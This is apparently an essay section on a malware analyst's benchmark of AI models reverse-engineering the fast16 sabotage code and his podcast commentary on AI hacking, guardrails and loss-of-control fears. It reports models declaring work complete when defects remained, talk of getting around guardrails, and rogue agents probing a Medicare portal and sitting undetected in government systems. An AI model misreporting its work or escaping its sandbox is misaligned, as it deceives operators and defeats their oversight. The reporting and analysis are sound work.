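OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage. It sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption, and it rejected edits that would have improved its statistics but made the code less accurate. However, it never assembled its work into a complete package for review. Raising its reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does on a problem, did not reliably help.

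The researchers ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only once, with a $100 budget. It lost 113 functions from its database, restored them from a backup and produced a decent attempt at the first stage. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but did not finish. They tended to call work ready when it still had visible defects, and the operators had to challenge them. The researchers were not sure that either model was better than Opus 4.6 for this kind of work.

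GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI introduced on 9 July in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), finished all eight stages in each of three runs at different effort settings. It also reported work as complete when it was not. But after a mistake, it usually changed its checking procedure as well as the faulty result, for example by recording file fingerprints even for routine operations.

### The compatibility theory

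Sol's most instructive mistake was to propose that fast16 might be a general compatibility component, meaning a harmless tool for keeping other programs working. It based this on a run in which it tried fast16's 101 rules on a larger collection of software and correctly found that some matched MOHID and PKPM as well as LS-DYNA.

Guerrero-Saade and his colleagues had noticed the same matches early in their own work. A match shows only that a short piece of code is present, but sabotage requires several changes that work together, so Sol next checked whether the matches in each program formed a working set. Those in LS-DYNA did, but those in PKPM and MOHID were a few scattered fragments, often because a rule had matched generic code that the compiler inserts into many programs.

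Sol then withdrew the theory, kept the measurements and went back to LS-DYNA as the main explanation. It also marked the theory as rejected in its files so that later analysis would not build on it. The researchers thought Sol's grounds for the correction were better than their own had been.

They called this ability project-scale recovery, meaning that a model withdraws a wrong claim, finds everything that depends on it and repairs all of it. Weaker models also noticed and fixed errors, but not consistently across the whole project. It is unclear at what stage Sol dropped the compatibility theory, or whether an operator prompted it to. The timing matters because Sol could read the published answer from the sixth stage onwards.

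### How much weight the test can bear

A model that finished all eight stages had help in solving fast16. By the second stage the operators had given it LS-DYNA, which SentinelLABS itself could name only as a candidate in April. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro acknowledged that they had few runs per model and that the operators' involvement was "consequential throughout". They recommended using such models under supervision, and Brownie2019's *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, a forum repost of SecurityWeek's coverage, quotes them as saying that senior reverse engineers "remain essential".

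The sandbox also could not remove anything a model had learned in training. SentinelLABS published its analysis in April and Sol came out in July, so Sol's training data may have included some of the answer. Sol's compatibility theory is some evidence against simple recall, since a model repeating the published account would probably not have proposed it.

A larger test, SRE-Bench, avoids this problem by using programs that nobody has published. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) describes 19 programs, which its developers built in different ways to produce 262 files, each with six tasks that a computer can mark. In results from DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, the best of five models, Sol, fully solved 31.5 per cent of the files. Sol also came first in Vals AI's September results, well ahead of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, if the scores follow the order of the names in the legend. However, Sol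 fully solved only 8 per cent of the malware files.

So SRE-Bench supports the ranking in *Sol Searching* but suggests that Sol is much less reliable with malware. Differences between the tests could explain this. Many SRE-Bench files are heavily protected against analysis, while SentinelLABS describes only lighter measures in fast16, such as encrypted code. SRE-Bench also has no human operator to challenge a model that stops too early.

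SentinelLABS released the finished IDA Pro databases, which other researchers can check against the malware. The team took the best candidate from Sol and had several models criticise and refine it, so the databases are not the output of a single run. The experiments used more than 23 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, but the researchers gave no price for a completed Sol run. A security team therefore cannot tell whether Sol would be cheaper than an expert.

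SentinelOne also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Frontier AI Reinforces the Future of Modern Cyber Defense*, the company says it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and has built much of what it learned into its own product. That gives it a reason to present AI analysis as useful, though no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. The article is more credible than an advertisement because it includes failures and stresses the need for supervision, but SentinelOne also used the test to promote a webinar.

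The webinar page, SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), is also the only public sign of later runs. It states that two of six model families, which it does not name, had completed the benchmark by September. In July, only Sol had done so. A second family had probably finished in the meantime, unless SentinelOne had changed how it counted. The page also mentions an automated check that reported "no failures" for a wrong conclusion. No detailed results for newer models seem to be public, so the comparison between models dates from mid-2026.

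## His public commentary on AI and hacking

Guerrero-Saade urged defenders to rely more on AI in his September 2025 LABScon keynote, *Steps to an Ecology of Cyber*, well before he tested it on fast16. Since then he has mostly discussed AI in public on Three Buddy Problem, the podcast he hosts with Ryan Naraine and Costin Raiu. Much of that discussion has been about the AI company Anthropic.

### The 2025 keynote

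According to LABScon's summary, he argued that cybersecurity was reaching the end of its experimental era. Companies had spent years adding complexity to software that followed no common standard, and the resulting systems were hard to control and too costly for people to manage unaided. The podcast's notes to the LABScon recording include the blunter statement that "this phase of our collective project has failed".

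On this view, defenders lack judgment more than anything else. A security product can raise thousands of alerts, but somebody has to decide which matter. Guerrero-Saade called large language models a "lossy compression of human knowledge" and thought they could make such decisions cheaply and in almost unlimited numbers, so that defenders would depend less on a few experts. He wanted designers to build this ability into their systems from the start.

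His title echoes *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, a 1972 book by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. He drew on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, and criticised "agonistic" design, which treats security purely as a contest with an opponent. According to the podcast's notes, he also invited the industry to reject its "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for values that the weak form in reaction to the strong. He presumably meant that defenders let attackers set their priorities.

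His later work on fast16 supports only part of this. A lossy summary of human knowledge is likely to keep what is common and lose what is rare, such as state malware. The first models tried on fast16 all failed when working alone. AI judgment will probably help most with routine alerts and least with the unusual cases that Guerrero-Saade investigates.

It is not always cheap either, given how many tokens the fast16 test used. The notes to Three Buddy Problem's August episode, *Inside OpenAI's Black Hat Confession*, mention another of his benchmarks, on which Anthropic's Opus 5 got stuck at 25 per cent. He had not published the benchmark, and it is unclear what the figure measured.

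Attackers can buy the same judgment. In an October 2026 interview, the hosts and Aaron Grattafiori of the security start-up Umbriel AI discussed a "brutal cost asymmetry" that makes attacks cheap and defence almost unaffordable. In the keynote, standardisation was part of the answer, because it would leave defenders with fewer kinds of system to understand. But a flaw in a widely used system exposes every organisation that runs it.

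In April 2026, Guerrero-Saade made a more radical proposal. According to Three Buddy Problem's *LLMs writing exploits, engineers losing skills* (2026), he argued for AI-generated operating systems that would never run anyone else's code. This would block supply-chain attacks like the one on 3CX, which he had investigated, because there would be no outside product for attackers to compromise. However, everyone would depend on the model that wrote the code, and a flaw in one machine's unique system would be hard for others to find or fix. The idea also fits poorly with his call for standardisation, unless the standards cover only how systems connect.

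He was due to give another keynote in September 2026, at a LABScon that had been described on the podcast since May as the "last-ever" one. The keynote's content does not appear to be public.

### The podcast and his tie to OpenAI

Naraine is a journalist, and Three Buddy Problem (2026) calls Raiu and Guerrero-Saade "malware paleontologists". Episodes come out roughly weekly and usually last more than two hours. The episode notes summarise the conversation and seldom separate one host's opinion from another's, so a phrase in them is not necessarily Guerrero-Saade's.

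LABScon lists Guerrero-Saade as a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group. His membership matters because much of the podcast's criticism is aimed at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He does not seem to hide the connection, since the council was a topic in the August episode. The hosts have also criticized OpenAI. In the same episode, they discussed OpenAI's account of how its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and struggled to decide "whether to clap or panic", according to Three Buddy Problem.

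### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government had used its model Claude to automate much of an attempt to steal sensitive information from around 30 organisations (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

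The hosts discussed the report that week in Three Buddy Problem's *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak, Chinese buses* (2025), and the episode's notes refer to Anthropic's "conflicting self-promotion". The objection is presumably that a company warning about attacks carried out with its product is also advertising the product's capabilities. Guerrero-Saade had made a similar complaint about security companies in 2016.

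The best reply is that Anthropic had evidence nobody else could see. A security company usually has to reconstruct an intrusion from the files left on a victim's machine, while the company that runs the model can read the attackers' instructions to it. A company's interest in publicity also doesn't make its findings false. The Metador report made SentinelOne look good too, but outsiders could check parts of it, whereas only Anthropic has the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do.

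Other specialists were divided. According to Murray, some respected experts treated the campaign as a warning and urged defenders to invest at once. Tom Uren, in Risky Biz's *AI-Powered espionage will favor China*, thought the campaign felt like a research project. But he expected the method to be very useful to attackers who do not need to reach a particular target, such as ransomware gangs and North Korean hackers, and less useful to Western intelligence agencies. Uren's reading seems the most sensible, because the campaign could be oversold and the method still important.

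AI also weakens a kind of evidence that Guerrero-Saade has relied on. The cost of Metador's implants, for instance, was one reason to suspect a contractor. If AI makes such implants cheap, their complexity will be much weaker evidence of who paid for them. In January 2026 the hosts of Three Buddy Problem discussed VoidLink, a China-linked set of hacking tools reportedly created entirely by AI. The notes to the show's *Cheap, AI-generated zero-days and the real meaning of ‘advanced’ malware* (2026) describe a "collapsing line" between elite groups and ordinary attackers.

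By September 2026 the podcast's tone had changed. Its notes called Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) "high-quality". The report covered six months of operations in which suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals had used Claude. It also tried to measure uplift, or how much more attackers could do with AI than without it. This is the closest thing to a change of mind on the subject, though the praise was for a different report and may not have been Guerrero-Saade's.

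The hosts also asked why anyone would run such attacks on Claude when Anthropic can watch them. An attacker can instead download a model and run it privately, so Anthropic's cases probably overrepresent attackers who are careless or who need the best available model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software.

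In the Three Buddy Problem episode *The Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing Shockwave* (2026), the hosts debated whether Mythos was a real step change. In one segment they discussed whether the announcement was "all a PR stunt", but the segment's title presents this as Raiu's take, so the suspicion should not be attributed to Guerrero-Saade. In another they compared how Mythos handles source code, which reverse engineers rarely have, with how it handles compiled programs.

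Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The announcement was therefore more than a stunt, though seven months is not a very long lead.

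In October the hosts interviewed Valentina Palmiotti, an IBM researcher who had used older Claude models to build a system that wrote attacks on the core of Windows. According to Three Buddy Problem, the system came within "a hair" of Mythos for about $180 per attack chain. Palmiotti is a specialist, so her result does not show that a beginner could do the same.

The hosts had also worried in April about who would patch all the flaws that AI found, and later events supported this concern. In October, an AI-assisted discovery in the web programming language PHP led governments to take websites offline. Guerrero-Saade and Naraine, without Raiu, discussed why patching had not kept up, according to Three Buddy Problem's *Episode Archive*. In November, all three hosts discussed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 948 Linux exploits that had cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

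A flood of flaws does not necessarily lead to a flood of attacks, because attackers still have to choose a target, get in and do something useful there. Grattafiori's interview dealt with why the attacks had not yet followed, and Palmiotti's had a segment titled "Where's the exploitpocalypse?".

### AI and the public malware report

Guerrero-Saade's investigative work is most visible in the episodes from spring 2026. In one about fast16, the hosts discussed the case for AI-powered reverse engineering. According to another segment, he had "sat on this sample for 7 years", which shows why the subject interests him. Old malware collections probably hold other programs that nobody has had time to understand.

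In the same episode, the hosts discussed "spiritual warfare", their term for the psychological effect of corrupting scientific calculations so that people stop trusting their computers. He also appeared in an NPR piece, *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, which Three Buddy Problem linked to in its June episode *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess*.

In May the hosts had discussed the decline of public reports on complex malware, how research had moved behind paywalls and into private groups, and how companies fall "sideways into intelligence brokerage". Guerrero-Saade had predicted much of this in 2016, when he proposed that firms share their findings more selectively. The episode's title calls the result "disappointing". Naraine may have written the title, but if Guerrero-Saade shares that view, he has come to regret an outcome his own proposal would have encouraged.

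AI makes analysis faster, so a small team could publish more, but a customer with a capable model may no longer need a written report. A June episode of Three Buddy Problem covered both "AI eating reverse engineering" and "the death of the malware report". The hosts also asked whether the AI companies would stay in cybersecurity. If those companies took over threat intelligence and then lost interest, few independent teams might be left.

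### Guardrails that hinder defenders

Guardrails are limits that make an AI model refuse or restrict some requests. They are a particular problem for malware analysts, who must ask many of the questions an attacker would, such as how a program hides or spreads. Guerrero-Saade has run into them in his own work. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, his co-author on the fast16 test, joined the podcast to discuss how AI had helped with the case and how to overcome the guardrails, according to Three Buddy Problem's *Find 50000 bugs, fix zero*.

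Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. In Three Buddy Problem's *Mythos, Fable, and Anthropic's Big Trust Problem* (2026), the hosts discussed the discovery that the company was silently giving some paying users worse results. A hidden downgrade is worse than an open refusal because the analyst doesn't know to try another tool, and may trust a poor answer and miss part of an implant. Anthropic soon walked back a policy on hidden limits that had angered AI researchers, according to headlines linked in the episode notes.

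In October the hosts returned to "defender-hostile guardrails", and later that month they contrasted the refusals with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that "happily does the work". GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The hosts had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about the model. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to defend itself.

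The podcast's notes from January, on how cheaply AI could produce exploits, also described guardrails as "mostly a comforting myth". That is in some tension with the complaint that guardrails lock out defenders. Both can be true of skilled people, since a determined attacker will lie to the model or switch to another one, while a company's analyst has to follow the rules. But if guardrails can slow down professionals at SentinelLABS, they probably stop some unskilled attackers too.

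Anthropic's September report is the strongest evidence for keeping some limits, because it describes real attackers using Claude. The obvious compromise is to give vetted defenders fuller access. Palmiotti received Mythos through such a programme, but the hosts complained in September that OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra in one that "nobody can get into". Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also spoke to them about refusals that leave defenders stuck. Their case for faster and wider vetting is therefore stronger than their case against guardrails in general. The effect of the limits also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, since restricting Claude delays attackers only briefly if a free model can soon do the same work.

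### Warnings of catastrophe

The hosts are most dismissive of people who warn that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. On 4 September 2026 they discussed the Hugging Face hack, Senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence, and well-funded AI safety non-profits. The notes include the question "Who are these people and what's their security expertise?" about these groups. A week later they discussed a San Francisco "death cult" and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The segment's title included the phrase "the doomer argument falls apart".

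They argued that the panic goes away if one swaps the word "agents" for "Python", a common programming language. Their point was that an AI agent is just software, and that a news story about a script breaking into a website would not frighten people. This is a useful check on excited reporting, and it suits researchers who have spent years working out what programs actually do. But the comparison leaves out what worries people about agents, which is that they choose their own steps towards a goal instead of following steps that somebody wrote.

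Asking about the critics' security expertise does not answer their argument either, and one such group soon produced relevant evidence. Later in September the hosts discussed a report by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, on rogue OpenAI agents that had probed an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI also took loss of control seriously. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

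These incidents show that companies can lose track of what their agents are doing, a kind of security problem Guerrero-Saade knows well. They do not show that AI will kill everyone, and the hosts have good reason to ask how such incidents would lead to that. In October, Guerrero-Saade and Naraine discussed the problem with Moussouris, including the idea of treating AI like malware in a sandbox. No one had noticed for 52 days that a model had ended up in Australian government systems. Moussouris wanted a board to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the one that examines American air crashes, with full-time investigators and the power to demand evidence.
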